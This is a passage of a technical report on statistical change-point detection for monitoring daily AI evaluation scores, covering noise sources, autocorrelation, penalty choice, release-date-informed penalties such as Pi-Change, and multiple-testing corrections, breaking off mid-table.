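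The split between data noise and prediction noise depends on the test and the settings. On CRUXEval, a benchmark of reasoning about code, Wang found that total noise was nearly the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8 (a higher temperature makes answers more random), but most of it was data noise at 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8.

Averaging repeated answers reduces prediction noise but not data noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models' scores must differ by 11 points to be statistically significant if the analyst ignores that both models answered the same questions. Matching the answers by question and averaging over repeated runs reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. For the monitoring team, running 500 fixed items four times a day would give a variance of about 0.5, compared with about 1.05 for running 2,000 fresh items for the same money.

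These figures come from comparisons between different models, or between checkpoints of a model in training, on tests with right and wrong answers. Repeated daily runs of one commercial service may behave differently. The variance also doesn't reflect the risk that a drop on the 500 fixed items won't extend to the wider pool. A team that wants to know whether the model got worse in general still needs new questions at some point.

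A team that switches to fixed items also needs to update σ². If it keeps dividing by 4.2, the one-point drop will still appear to gain 5.4, and the team will lose the benefit of switching. Using too small a variance causes false alarms. If the team cut its test to 100 fresh items for two weeks, the variance would rise to 21, and a threshold of 9.6 calculated with the old value would act like one of 1.9. *Segmentation and Estimation of Change-point Models* (2016) describes a false positive that probably arose this way, in a stretch where the variance was well above the average used in the calculation. Dividing each day's squared deviation by that day's variance avoids the problem.

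The normal approximation is good for 500 items at a 70% pass rate but poor for rare failures, such as a safety test that a model fails about once in ten days. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz simulated series of 1,000 counts with a similarly low average, which rose from 0.075 to 0.125 halfway through. They set two change-point tests to a 5% false-alarm rate. The test designed for counts detected the change in 50% of the series, and the test based on the normal approximation detected it in 20%.

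### When one day's score resembles the last

The penalties in the table assume that each day's noise is independent of the previous day's. This could easily be false for a deployed service. If heavy load makes a provider's servers time out more often for a week, that week's scores will all be low. As Grantham and colleagues put it, positive correlation produces clusters of errors with the same sign, and a cluster can look like a shift in the mean.

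Suppose that the correlation between neighbouring days is ρ and fades geometrically, so that days two apart have a correlation of ρ², and so on. Then the variance of a long average is larger than under independence by a factor of

(1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)

For ρ = 0.3, the factor (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ) is 1.3 / 0.7, or about 1.86. Chance gains grow by the same factor, so a threshold of 9.6 gives the same false-alarm rate as a threshold of 9.6 / 1.86 ≈ 5.2 would with independent scores. At a single fixed location, that rate rises from 0.2% to 2.3%. The value 1.86 is an upper limit, and the factor is smaller for short segments.

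The usual way of estimating σ² makes this worse. Analysts often estimate it from the differences between neighbouring scores, because a real change point affects only one difference. But positive correlation makes neighbouring scores closer together, and Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz show that this reduces the estimate to 1 − ρ times the true variance. With ρ = 0.3, the two errors together reduce the effective threshold from 9.6 to about 3.6, which is below AIC's.

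This is a reason to be careful with the advice in *How Short Is Too Short?* (Li, 2026), a simulation study for ecologists. The study recommends PELT with the 2 ln n penalty for correlated data because PELT kept 85–91% power at correlations of 0.3 to 0.6. But Li estimated the variance from neighbouring differences, so the correlation would have lowered the variance estimate and therefore the threshold. With a lower threshold, PELT finds more real changes but also more false ones. The study doesn't report how often PELT found changes in series that had none.

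The simplest remedy is to replace σ² with the long-run variance, which is σ² multiplied by the factor above. With ρ = 0.3, this raises the variance from 4.2 to about 7.8. Keeping σ² and raising β from 9.6 to 17.8 has the same effect. In simulations by Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz, this kind of correction held the false-alarm rate at or below its target. The correction also reduces power, lowering the chance of detecting the two-point drop from 94% to about 62%.

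It is hard to estimate ρ because a real change also looks like correlation. If the model's pass rate fell by three points halfway through the record and the daily noise were completely independent, a calculation over all 120 days that ignored the drop would give a correlation of about 0.35. Correcting for that correlation would make the real drop harder to find. Climate scientists face the same ambiguity. Grantham and colleagues discuss an apparent surge in global warming since 1974 that stops being statistically significant once the analysis allows for a correlation of about 0.53 between successive errors.

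A monitoring team can reduce the ambiguity by estimating ρ from a long stretch in which it has good reason to believe nothing changed, or from the deviations within segments. Other methods estimate the correlation and the change points together. *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise* (2020) reports that one such method produced more false positives in tests when it fitted the wrong noise model.

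No published study seems to have measured the day-to-day correlation of AI evaluation scores, so 0.3 is only an illustration. The size of the problem depends heavily on the true value. *Two-stage data segmentation permitting multiscale change points, heavy tails and dependence* (2019) found that a light penalty was enough to suppress false positives at a correlation of 0.3, but a much heavier one was needed at 0.9.

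### Shifts that do not come from the model

A single bad day can produce two change points. Suppose an outage causes some requests to fail on day 60 and the score drops to 60%, ten points below normal. Giving that day its own segment improves the fit by about 23.6, more than the BIC penalty of 19.1 for two change points, so PELT would report a fall and a recovery. The service did get worse that day, but a team looking for lasting regressions doesn't want an alarm for it.

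The biweight cost is a robust cost that limits how much one day can count. It equals the squared deviation up to a maximum of K, and stays at K however extreme the score is. *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers* (2016) proves that every segment must be longer than β / K days, because merging a segment into its neighbour saves a penalty of β and adds at most K for each day in it. With β = 9.6 and K = 3, every segment lasts at least four days, so neither a one-day outage nor a real regression that the provider fixes within three days can form one. Costs that keep growing, but more slowly than the square, such as the absolute deviation, don't prevent one-day segments, because a sufficiently extreme score will still form its own segment.

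If the evaluators replace the model that grades the answers, or update the harness (the software that sends the questions and collects the replies), the scores may shift permanently even though the monitored model is the same. The distribution of the scores did change, so detecting the shift isn't a false alarm in the statistical sense. No penalty can filter out such shifts, and larger ones pass the threshold more easily.

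The best protection against mistaking a change in the test for a regression is a fixed reference model, such as one with downloadable weights that the team runs on its own machines and never updates. The team tests it each day with the same items, harness and grader. If its score and the monitored model's score fall on the same day, the cause is probably the test. The team can also subtract one score from the other and search the differences for change points.

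Subtracting the reference model's score may add little noise. If the two models' scores were independent, the variance would double to 8.4. But models of similar ability tend to find the same questions hard, and Wang's rule of thumb is that the difference between two models' scores on shared questions has about the same variance as one model's score. With fresh items each day, the variance would then stay near 4.2. With fixed items, there is no day-to-day data noise to cancel, so subtraction would double the variance from 2.1 to 4.2. It would then be better to run the reference model several times a day and average its scores, or to use it only to check alarms.

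These benefits have only been calculated, since no published monitoring study appears to have tried the set-up. A reference model also can't reveal every change in the test. If a new grader penalises long answers and only the monitored model is verbose, only its score will fall. If the team stores the raw answers, it can regrade old ones with the new grader and measure the effect directly.

### Several metrics at once

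A team will usually watch more than one score, and every extra series is another opportunity for a false alarm. With ten independent metrics and a 10% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The chance is lower if the metrics overlap, for instance because the team computes them from the same answers. It is 10% for ten identical metrics.

Raising the penalty β brings the overall false-alarm rate back down. Each metric's rate falls roughly in proportion to e^(−β/2), so cutting it tenfold requires raising β by about 2 ln 10 ≈ 4.6. Ten metrics with β = 14.2 would have about the same overall false-alarm rate as one metric with β = 9.6, but the chance of catching the two-point drop in any one metric would fall from 94% to 81%.

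At a larger scale, preventing every false alarm becomes impractical. A company that monitors 1,000 series at a 5% rate should expect about 50 false alarms every four months even if none of its models changes. It may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported change points that are false. *An Optimal False Discovery Rate Controlling Procedure for Changepoint Detection* (2026) aims to do this. If 200 of the 1,000 series had got worse, 50 false alarms among 250 might be tolerable. If only five had, engineers would spend nearly all their time investigating false alarms.

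## Why a change at a known date needs less evidence

Much of BIC's penalty of 9.6 is needed only because the team searches for the date. The penalty keeps the false-alarm rate near 5% when the team takes the largest of 119 gains. If the team had named a single date before looking at the scores, it would compute only one gain. In an unchanged series, that gain exceeds 3.84 (the square of 1.96, the usual cut-off for comparing two averages) 5% of the time. AIC's penalty of 4.0 is therefore about right for one date chosen in advance, though it is far too low for a search.

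Lund and Shi (2025), in *Single Changepoint Procedures*, give climate scientists thresholds for both known and unknown dates. For a known date, the difference between the averages before and after it must exceed 1.96 standard deviations. For an unknown date, the largest difference must exceed 3.01 to 3.23, depending on whether the search leaves out 10%, 5% or 1% of the record at each end. Squaring the unknown-date thresholds gives gains of 9.0 to 10.4. The search has to leave out part of each end because the threshold would otherwise rise without limit as the record got longer.

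Leaving out the end is a problem for monitoring, where recent days matter most. *Structural Breaks* (Hansen, 2012), a set of lecture slides for economists, recommends searching only the middle 70% of the record, which would exclude the last 18 of the 120 days. A known date avoids this problem. If a release went out after day 115, the team could compare the last five scores with the 115 before them, and a three-point drop would give a gain of about 10.3.

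The difference in waiting time can be large. Suppose the team has 90 days of stable scores and the model then gets one point worse. With a threshold of 3.84, the noise-free gain is large enough after about 20 more days. With a threshold of 9.6, it takes about 73. (Both figures are for a single analysis at the end, because testing every day creates further chances of a false alarm.)

### Documented and undocumented changes in climate records

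Climate scientists have used this distinction for decades. A weather station's readings can shift when someone moves or replaces the thermometer. Lund and Shi cite an estimate that US stations average about six such changes per century, about half of which shift the mean. Station records often document when these changes happened. RHTest, a program from Canada's weather service, tests for the resulting shifts and applies a lower threshold to a documented change than to an undocumented one.

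Wang and Feng's *RHTest (0.9) User Manual* (2004) illustrates this with a series of January values from one station. In a 38-year segment, the program finds a possible shift between 1933 and 1934, with a test statistic of 6.613. If the station's records show no cause, the shift is not significant, because the threshold for 90% confidence at an unknown date is 9.25. If they do show one, the same statistic gives 98.55% confidence. A second shift, in 1956, has a statistic of 14.5, which passes the 95% threshold of 11.02 with or without records. Documentation therefore matters only for shifts of intermediate size.

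The thresholds for unknown dates come from a 2003 note by Xiaolan Wang, which the manual reprints. (She is not the Wang who measured the noise in AI evaluations.) In her model, a series has a straight-line trend throughout, and its level may shift once. The noise is independent and normally distributed, with a constant variance that the program estimates from the data. For a possible shift after observation c, the statistic is

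F(c) = (SSE₀ − SSE(c)) / (SSE(c) / (n − 3))

Here SSE₀ is the sum of squared deviations from the best single line, and SSE(c) is the sum when the line may jump after c. The numerator is the improvement in fit and the denominator estimates the noise variance, so F(c) is the gain from the previous sections with a trend added. At a fixed date, F(c) follows a standard F distribution with 1 and n − 3 degrees of freedom. With 38 years of data, a value from that distribution exceeds 6.613 about 1.45% of the time, which gives the 98.55%.

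No standard table covers the largest F(c) over all dates, so Xiaolan Wang simulated 100,000 unchanged series for each of several lengths. The 95% threshold is 15.6 for ten observations, because so few observations give an unreliable estimate of the variance. It falls to about 11.1 and stays there between 50 and 150 observations, then rises slowly to 12.1 for 2,500 as the number of possible dates grows.

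A team should check the model behind 11.1 before using it. The scores in the worked example have no trend, and a search for a shift between two constant levels needs only about 9.6. Lund and Shi's tables show the same difference, with squared thresholds of 11.1 to 12.0 for a series with a common trend and 9.0 to 10.4 for one without. Fitting an unnecessary trend also reduces the gain, because a sloping line can fit part of a late drop. For a drop after day 90, the trend would cut the noise-free gain by more than half.

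### One date, four dates, thirty dates

The team in the worked example has four release dates. If it tests all four with a threshold of 3.84, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 16%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With four dates, each test is allowed a rate of 5% / 4 = 1.25%, which raises the threshold to 6.2. With thirty dates, each is allowed 0.17%, and the threshold is 9.9.

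For each threshold, the table shows the smallest drop after day 90 whose gain would reach the threshold by day 120 if the scores had no noise. The last column shows how often the gain from noisy scores would pass the threshold at day 90 if the true drop were one point.

| What the team tests | Threshold | Smallest drop | Chance of catching a one-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One known date | 3.8 | 0.85 points | 64% |
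| Any of four known dates | 6.2 | 1.08 points | 43% |
| Any of thirty known dates | 9.9 | 1.36 points | 20% |
| Unknown date, constant levels | 9.6 | 1.34 points | 22% |
| Unknown date, Xiaolan Wang's threshold | 11.1 | 1.44 points | 15% |

If the team knows the one date on which the model could have changed, its chance of catching a one-point drop rises from 22% to 64%. With four possible dates, the chance is still about twice what it would be without knowing them. With thirty, the Bonferroni threshold is higher than the one for searching every day, so the team would do better to ignore the dates. The two thresholds are equal at about 25 dates, or one release every five days.

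The Bonferroni correction overstates the loss because it ignores the overlap between gains at neighbouring dates. By a standard approximation, thirty evenly spaced dates need a threshold of about 8.4, which a drop of 1.25 points would reach. That drop is still less than a tenth of a point smaller than the one a full search needs. For the four actual release dates, which are further apart, the correct threshold is about 6.0, compared with 6.2 under Bonferroni.

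Known dates add little when the drop is large. With four known dates, the chance of detecting the two-point drop after day 90 rises only from 94% to 98%. The dates help most with drops of around one point, which a full search usually misses.

These figures assume the model's level was constant for the first 90 days. If the release after day 70 also changed that level, only the 20 scores between the two releases are a fair baseline for the later one. The smallest detectable drop then rises from 0.85 to 1.16 points at a single known date, and from 1.34 to 1.83 points in a full search. RHTest has the same limitation, which is why the 1933 shift was judged on 38 years of data rather than the whole record.

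### Finding the change first and the release afterwards

The lower threshold is valid only if the date comes from somewhere other than the scores. RHTest's procedure can break this condition because the user runs the search first, then looks in the station's records for anything that happened "at or near" each candidate (the manual doesn't define "near"), and treats the matched candidates as documented.

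Searching for a shift before checking the records for a matching event does not by itself raise the false-alarm rate. If the records contain a single date and the search picks exactly that date, the rate is no higher than if the user had tested only that date. The rate rises when there are several dates to match, when a near miss counts as a match, or when the user decides what counts as an event after seeing the candidate shift. The 1933 shift was the largest in its segment but fell short of the 90% threshold, so an unchanged record of that length would produce a largest shift at least this large more than 10% of the time. The more freely the user can match the shift to an event, the closer the true false-alarm rate comes to that figure and the less the 98.55% means.

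The same thing can happen to the team in the worked example if it searches the record and accepts any change point with a gain above 3.84, provided that one of the four releases is close enough to explain it. The table shows how often this would produce a false alarm in a record where nothing changed, and the threshold that would bring the rate back to 5%. Both are approximations for independent, normally distributed noise.

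| Furthest accepted distance from a release | Possible change points covered | False-alarm rate at 3.84 | Threshold for a 5% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day only | 4 | 16% | 6.0 |
| 3 days | 28 | 23% | 7 |
| 7 days | 60 | 33% | 8 |
| No limit | 119 | about 50% | 9.6 |

If the team allows a week on either side of each release, four releases cover half the record. If it also counts changes to system prompts and safety filters, it may have thirty dates, one every four days. Every day is then within two days of some event, so the team can attribute any change point it finds to an event, and its false-alarm rate is about 50%.

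Christiano (1988), in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, examined the claim that the growth trend of US output had changed at some point since the Second World War. He simulated 1,000 series with no such change, picked the date in each with the strongest evidence for one, and tested that date as if he had chosen it before seeing the data. The test was supposed to give a false alarm in 5% of the series. It did so in 65–72% when he could pick from 154 quarters, in 24–28% when he could pick only from the 40 quarters of the 1970s, and in 17–20% when he could pick only from the 24 quarters after the first oil shock.

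In the actual data, the strongest evidence was for a change in early 1950. A test that treated this date as known in advance gave a chance of about 0.5% of seeing such strong evidence in an unchanged series. When Christiano accounted for having picked the date from the data, the chance rose to over 40%. His test allowed both the level and the slope to change, and his data were autocorrelated, so these percentages don't carry over to AI scores. Searching for the date still raises the risk of a false alarm, since searching even a fairly narrow window of dates made false alarms several times more common than the test's stated rate.

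A date can also depend on the data even when nobody has run a search. Hansen (1992) gives the example of the 1974 oil shock, which economists "know" slowed growth only because they saw growth slow afterwards. An analyst who picks 1974 for that reason has already looked at the data informally, so the ordinary threshold no longer applies. *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit Root and Trend Break Hypotheses* (1992) also treats the date of such a break as unknown for this reason.

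The same problem can arise in AI monitoring. Suppose a provider releases ten versions in a year and users complain about one of them. If the team then tests only that release, with a threshold of 3.84, it has used the complaints to choose the date. The threshold is too low if the complaints are related to the noise in the team's scores. They could be, because users may have seen the same published scores or experienced the same temporary fault. Christiano makes a similar point about researchers who report looking at only a few dates, since a colleague who had looked at many more may have suggested those dates. It is safer to correct for all ten releases, or to test the suspected one on new scores that nobody has seen.

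### Fixing the dates in advance

The lower threshold is justified only if the team decides which dates count before it looks at the scores. For example, it could include every entry in the provider's changelog that mentions a new model version and exclude changes to prices and documentation. The team also has to fix the width of any window around those dates in advance. If a release reaches users over three days, a three-day window is reasonable, but the team should then raise the threshold to account for the extra positions where a change could be detected.

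Wang and Feng describe a version of this approach in *RHtestV2 User Manual* (2007), written for a later version of the program. Users who know all the documented changes that could have shifted the series can enter them directly and test each one. They can also still use the older method of searching for shifts first. The manual calls shifts "Type-1" if they are significant without any records, and "Type-0" if they could be significant only with support from records. In one example, the program finds ten Type-1 shifts and 18 Type-0 candidates, and the records support only two of the 18. In another, the user moves two shifts to their documented dates, one and two months from the dates the search found.

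In these two examples, after the user has discarded the weakest shifts and retested the rest, every remaining shift is significant even without documentation. A lower threshold therefore doesn't necessarily change the final list, but two teaching examples can't show how often documentation makes a difference in practice.

Known dates can't replace the full search, because a regression may begin on any day. If the team tests the four releases at a threshold of 6.2 and also searches the whole record at 9.6, it uses its 5% false-alarm allowance twice, and the overall rate could approach 10%. It could instead give each test half the allowance. The threshold would then be about 7.5 on the four release dates and, from Lund and Shi's figures, about 11.1 on all other days. This is a simple form of date-informed penalty. The chance of catching a one-point drop after day 90 would rise from 22% to 34%,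 but for a drop of the same size on a day without a release, with the same number of scores on either side, it would fall to 15%.

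## Penalties that vary with release dates

Splitting the 5% false-alarm allowance gave the team two penalties, 7.5 on the four release dates and 11.1 on every other day. More generally, each day t can have its own penalty g(t), and the search then minimises

(sum of segment costs) + (sum of g(t) over the change points)

Killick and colleagues specified PELT for a penalty that doesn't depend on where the change points are. To use release dates, a team therefore has to choose a sensible g(t) and check that PELT still finds the best segmentation with it.

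### From prior odds to a discount

Suppose that before looking at any scores, the team believes day t is a change point with probability p(t), independently of the other days. The prior probability of a particular set of change points, divided by the prior probability of no changes, is then the product of the odds p(t) / (1 − p(t)) over the days in the set.

The scores provide the rest of the evidence. With normal noise of known variance, the likelihood of the scores under a given segmentation, with each level set to its segment's mean, is proportional to e^(−cost/2), where "cost" is the sum of the segment costs. Multiplying this by the prior odds gives the plausibility of the whole segmentation. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −2 turns the most plausible segmentation into the one that minimises

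cost + sum over change points of 2 ln( (1 − p(t)) / p(t) )

The second term is a penalty that varies with time. If the odds of a change on one day are r times those on another, the two penalties differ by 2 ln r. For small probabilities, the ratio of the odds is practically the same as the ratio of the probabilities. So if a change is five times as likely on a release date as on an ordinary day, the penalty on the release date is lower by 2 ln 5, or about 3.2. In software that uses half of this cost, the difference is also halved, to about 1.6.

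The formula also gives a value for the penalty itself. BIC's penalty of 9.6 corresponds to odds of 1 to 120 for a change on each day, or roughly one expected change per record. But this value depends on how the analyst treats the unknown level after the change, which affects the penalties for release dates and ordinary days alike. It is safer to use the prior odds only for the difference between the two penalties, and to set their overall size by the false-alarm rate.

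A team may find it hard to judge whether "five times as likely" is a strong belief. With four release dates and 115 other possible change points, a ratio of five means that about 15% of changes fall on release dates. If the team expects half of changes to fall on them, r is about 29 and the discount is 6.7. If it expects 80%, r is 115 and the discount is 9.5. Subtracting 9.5 from a penalty of 9.6 would leave almost no penalty on release dates, and PELT would report a change at most releases whether or not the model had changed. A team with such a strong belief has to raise the penalty on ordinary days instead.

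*Multiple Changepoint Detection with Partial Information on Changepoint Times* (Li, Lund and Hewaarachchi, 2015) uses a factor of about five for documented changes at weather stations. That number does not carry over to AI releases.

### How Pi-Change sets the penalty

Jacobs and Chen published Pi-Change, a version of PELT with a date-informed penalty, in May 2026. It starts with a bell-shaped curve, or Gaussian kernel, around each known date c:

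kernel(t) = e^( −(t − c)² / (2w²) )

The kernel is 1 on the date itself and falls towards 0 on both sides. The spread w, measured in observations, determines how fast it falls. Pi-Change then multiplies together one term for each date:

S(t) = product over all dates of (1 − kernel(t))

If t is one of the known dates, one of the terms is zero, so S(t) is zero. If t is far from all the known dates, every term is close to one, and so is S(t). S(t) is lower on a day near two releases than it would be with either release alone, but it is never below zero. Jacobs and Chen took the idea from a rule for combining several possible causes of one effect, in which any single cause is enough.

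The penalty is

g(t) = β + λ S(t)

The penalty equals β on a known release date and approaches β + λ far from any such date. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary PELT. Jacobs and Chen recommend a λ about as large as β, so that the dates influence the result without outweighing the scores.

The table shows the effect around one isolated release, with β = λ = 9.6 and a spread of three days. The third column gives the penalty converted back into prior odds. The last column gives the smallest drop whose noise-free gain reaches the penalty, with 90 scores before the drop and 30 after.

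| Days from the release | Penalty | Implied odds of a change, relative to a distant day | Smallest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6 | 122 | 1.34 points |
| 1 | 10.1 | 94 | 1.37 points |
| 3 | 13.4 | 18 | 1.58 points |
| 6 | 17.9 | 1.9 | 1.83 points |
| Far away | 19.2 | 1 | 1.89 points |

The gain grows with the square of the drop, so doubling the penalty raises the smallest detectable drop by 41% (a factor of √2). The waiting time increases by more. After 90 stable days, the noise-free gain from a two-point drop exceeds the penalty in about 12 days if the drop falls on a release date, and in about 26 if it is far from any release. A one-point drop on a release date takes 73 days, the same as under BIC, but one far from any release takes more than two years, because 90 earlier scores are barely enough to establish such a small difference.

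The recommended λ also implies a strong belief that changes happen near releases. If all four releases in the worked example have this kernel, about 91% of changes are expected within three days of a release. A team that believes only in the factor of five should set λ to 3.2. The penalty would then rise from 9.6 on a release date to 12.8 far from any release, and the smallest detectable drop would rise by 15% instead of 41%.

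### Why the search is still exact

Let F(s) again be the lowest total for the first s scores. The recursion becomes

F(s) = minimum over t = 0, 1, …, s − 1 of ( F(t) + C(t+1..s) + g(t) )

with F(0) = 0 and g(0) = 0, because starting the record on day 1 does not require a change point. Jacobs and Chen write the minimum from t = 1. A program that copied their formula literally would never consider the possibility that nothing changed, so it has to include t = 0 as well.

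The earlier swapping argument still proves the recursion. If the last change point is at t, its penalty is g(t) however the earlier scores are divided, and each earlier change point has a penalty that depends only on its own date. Replacing the segmentation of the first t scores with one that has a lower penalised total would therefore still lower the overall total.

This argument would fail if the penalty on one change point depended on the others. For example, a rule that reduced the penalty for only one change per release, or that penalised the third change less than the second, would require a different search.

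The pruning rule needs one more adjustment. After computing F(s), PELT can drop an earlier candidate t for good if

F(t) + C(t+1..s) + g(t) + K ≥ F(s) + g(s)

The proof is the earlier one with g(t) and g(s) in place of β. For any later day T, splitting the final segment at day s lowers its cost by at least K (zero for squared deviations), so

F(t) + C(t+1..T) + g(t)

≥ F(t) + C(t+1..s) + g(t) + K + C(s+1..T)

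≥ F(s) + g(s) + C(s+1..T)

Candidate s is therefore at least as good as t on every later day. If the penalty is constant, g(t) and g(s) cancel, leaving the old rule.

Anyone adapting an existing PELT program has to change both formulas. Suppose the scores are 70, 70, 70, 66, 66, 66 with a noise variance of 1, and the penalty is 4 for a change after day 2 and 20 on every other day. The best segmentation has its change point at day 2, with a total of 16 (12 for fitting one score of 70 and three of 66 as a single segment, plus the penalty of 4). But the old rule would discard day 2 after the third score, because splitting three identical scores doesn't improve the fit. The program would then return a change point at day 3 with a total of 20. The new rule keeps day 2 because the penalty at day 3 is 16 higher. For a few hundred scores, a team can avoid the problem by not pruning.

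### How the discount can move a change point

In the six-score example, the drop began after day 3, but the best segmentation put it at day 2 because the penalty there was lower. A date-informed penalty can also misplace a drop when the numbers are realistic.

Suppose the release after day 90 is harmless, but the model's score drops by two points after day 96 for another reason. Without noise, a change point at day 96 has a gain of 18.3, and the Pi-Change penalty six days from a release is 17.9. A change point at day 91 fits less well, with a gain of 14.3, but its penalty is only 10.1, so Pi-Change reports day 91. The team learns that the model got worse, but the reported date is five days too early and makes the release look responsible. PELT, with a constant penalty of 9.6, would have reported day 96. Either penalty would give the correct date for a three-point drop, because each day of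 misplacement would then reduce the gain by more.

Because the penalty is lower at release dates, a team should not treat the reported date as independent evidence about the cause. It can fix all the segments except the one being investigated and search again with a constant penalty. If the best date moves away from the release, the lower penalty caused the match.

Pi-Change also doesn't show how uncertain a date is, a limitation that Jacobs and Chen acknowledge. One alternative is to compute a set of plausible dates. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Changepoint Localization and Root Cause Analysis with Corrupted Observations*, test every possible date in a record that contains one change. They shuffle the readings before and after the candidate date and discard the date if the real order looks too unusual among the shuffled ones. To use prior information, they give each date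 a weight v, with the weights averaging one, and test the date at a level of

the smaller of α / v and α_max

A likely date has a large weight and is tested at a stricter level, so it is harder to discard. With α = 5%, a date with a weight of 5 is tested at 1%. A date with a weight of 0.25 would be tested at 20%, but the user can cap this at 10% by setting α_max. With that cap, the set of remaining dates contains the true date at least 90% of the time, even if every weight is wrong. This guarantee requires that scores within a segment be interchangeable, so it would fail if scores on neighbouring days were correlated. The method also assumes that a change occurred, so it is more useful for locating a change after an alarm than for raising the alarm.

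The constant λ similarly limits the damage. No day's penalty exceeds β + λ, so if any single change point brings a gain above β + λ, the best segmentation has at least one change point. With β = λ = 9.6, badly chosen dates can hide a drop with a gain of 15, but not one with a gain of 20.

Some methods accept dates as hard constraints. *Labeled Optimal Partitioning* (Hocking and Srivastava, 2020) presents an algorithm that lets the user mark regions of a series as containing a change or not, and always respects those labels. Such a label would suit a past incident that the provider has confirmed. Labelling every release as a change would be a mistake, since the algorithm would then have to report a change even when the release was harmless.

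### Choosing the spread

*Getting Started with Pi-Change*, a guide on CRAN, the main package archive for the R programming language, says that no single spread suits every case. It recommends trying several and reporting whether the conclusions hold. In the guide's example, spreads of 3, 6 and 12 all put the change point in the same place. This is an easy test, because the simulated shift is nearly six times the standard deviation of the noise and no reasonable penalty would change the result. The one-point drops that matter in this report's worked example are about half a standard deviation.

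Jacobs and Chen used a spread of 130 observations, about six months of trading, for daily oil prices, and described that value as specific to that application. They used 30 for daily data on workplace visits during the Covid-19 pandemic. Neither number is a useful starting point for AI releases, because a provider can switch a service to a new model in hours or days.

The software measures the spread in observations, even when the user enters calendar dates. A spread of three therefore covers three days for a model tested daily and about ten days for an expensive model tested twice a week. A team that monitors both kinds of model should convert the spread from days to observations separately for each.

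Widening the kernel to express uncertainty about a release date also raises the overall prior odds of a change near the release, and so raises the false-alarm rate. This happens because Pi-Change lowers the penalty on neighbouring days but keeps it at β on the date itself. If the team is sure that a release took effect on one of three days but doesn't know which, each day should get a third of the prior odds, and the discount on each should shrink by 2 ln 3, or about 2.2. Pi-Change doesn't make this adjustment.

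The implied prior is also narrower than the kernel the team draws. Three days from the release, the kernel is still at 61% of its peak, but the implied odds of a change are only 15% of those on the release date. A plot of e^(−g(t)/2), which is nearly proportional to the implied probability, shows the team's assumptions more accurately.

### When releases come every week

The spread also has to be small compared with the time between releases. With weekly releases and a spread of three days, the kernels overlap so much that S(t) reaches only about 0.24 midway between two releases. With β = λ = 9.6, the penalty varies only between 9.6 and about 11.9, so the release dates have little influence and the main effect is a somewhat higher penalty throughout the week.

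For releases G days apart, S(t) at the midpoint is approximately

( 1 − e^(−G² / (8w²)) )²

It reaches 0.9 when G is about five times w. If the spread is three days, releases therefore need to be at least 15 days apart, as they are in the worked example. For weekly releases, the spread should be no more than about a day and a half. With a release every day, S(t) is zero everywhere and Pi-Change is identical to PELT.

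Jacobs and Chen's UK application has this problem. They entered eight pandemic dates, including 31 October and 2, 8 and 26 December 2020, with a spread of 30 days. By their formula, S(t) stays below 0.004 from 31 October to 26 December. These four events therefore act as a single eight-week window with the lowest possible penalty, and the prior can't help determine which of them changed people's behaviour, or whether the change fell between them.

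Narrowing the kernel restores the contrast between days, but it does not make frequent releases more informative. If there are 17 releases in 120 days and a change is five times as likely on each release date as on an ordinary day, 45% of changes should fall on release dates, but each release date accounts for less than 3%. The team may do better keeping only the releases that could plausibly affect its test. It could also multiply each kernel by a number between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a new model and 0.5 for an edited system prompt. With β = λ = 9.6, the penalty on the day of the prompt edit would be 14.4. Pi-Change as published gives every date the same strength, but its proofs would still hold with these multipliers.

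### Raising the penalty or lowering it

With its usual settings, Pi-Change keeps the penalty at β or higher, raising it only away from known dates. So if PELT finds no change in a series with a constant penalty β, Pi-Change finds none either.

The proof is short. If PELT reports no change, then for every set of m change points,

(sum of segment costs) + mβ ≥ C(1..n)

Since g(t) is at least β on every day, the sum of the m penalties g(t) is at least mβ. Replacing mβ with that sum can only increase the left-hand side, so no set of change points beats the segmentation without any. (If there is a tie, both methods must prefer no change.)

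Therefore, raising the penalty away from releases can't increase the share of unchanged records with a false alarm. But the proof uses only g(t) ≥ β, so a constant penalty of 13 or 100 would have the same property without using any dates. To find out whether the dates help, one has to compare Pi-Change with a constant penalty that has the same false-alarm rate.

The proof also covers only series in which PELT finds no changes. When PELT does find changes, a date-informed penalty can put change points where PELT had none, as with the drop that moved from day 96 to day 91. In Jacobs and Chen's simulations, Pi-Change reported more changes that they considered irrelevant than PELT did.

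Lowering the penalty on release dates increases false alarms on those dates, so the team has to compensate with a higher penalty on other days. Geneticists face the same problem when they test hundreds of thousands of genetic variants and have reason to suspect a few of them. In *Genome-Wide Significance Levels and Weighted Hypothesis Testing*, Roeder and Wasserman (2009) describe a weighted version of the Bonferroni correction. The ordinary correction allows each of m tests a false-alarm rate of α / m, where α is the overall false-alarm rate. The weighted version allows test j a rate of α w_j / m, where the weights w_j are not negative and average one.

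Wasserman and Roeder (2006) prove in *Weighted Hypothesis Testing* that this keeps the chance of at least one false alarm at or below α. That chance is no more than the sum of the separate chances, which is α / m times the sum of the weights. If the weights average one, they sum to at most m, so the total is at most α. The guarantee holds even if the weights are badly wrong, provided that nobody chose them by looking at the same data.

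Poor weights reduce power, but often very little. Suppose ten of 1,000 tests get ten times the weight of the others, and a real effect has a 50% chance of detection without weights. By Roeder and Wasserman's formula, that chance rises to 72% if the effect is in one of the ten favoured tests and falls only to 49% if it is not. The drop is small because each of the other 990 tests loses only 8% of its allowance.

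The method needs adjusting for PELT because its guarantee limits the sum of each date's separate chance of a false alarm. At a penalty of 9.6, that sum is 23%, but the actual false-alarm rate is 5%. Giving release dates five times the weight of other days would change the penalties to 6.9 on release dates and 9.8 elsewhere. The sum would stay at 23%, but the actual rate would rise to 6 or 7%, because gains at widely spaced release dates overlap less than gains on neighbouring days. The team should therefore fix the shape of g(t) first, then move the whole curve up or down until simulated records without changes give the intended false-alarm rate.

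The next table compares five penalties for the 120-day record with four releases. In the last two columns, the drop has 90 scores before it and 30 after. All the rates are approximations for independent, normally distributed noise.

| Penalty | On a release date | Far from releases | False-alarm rate | Chance of catching a one-point drop on a release date | Chance of catching a two-point drop far from releases |
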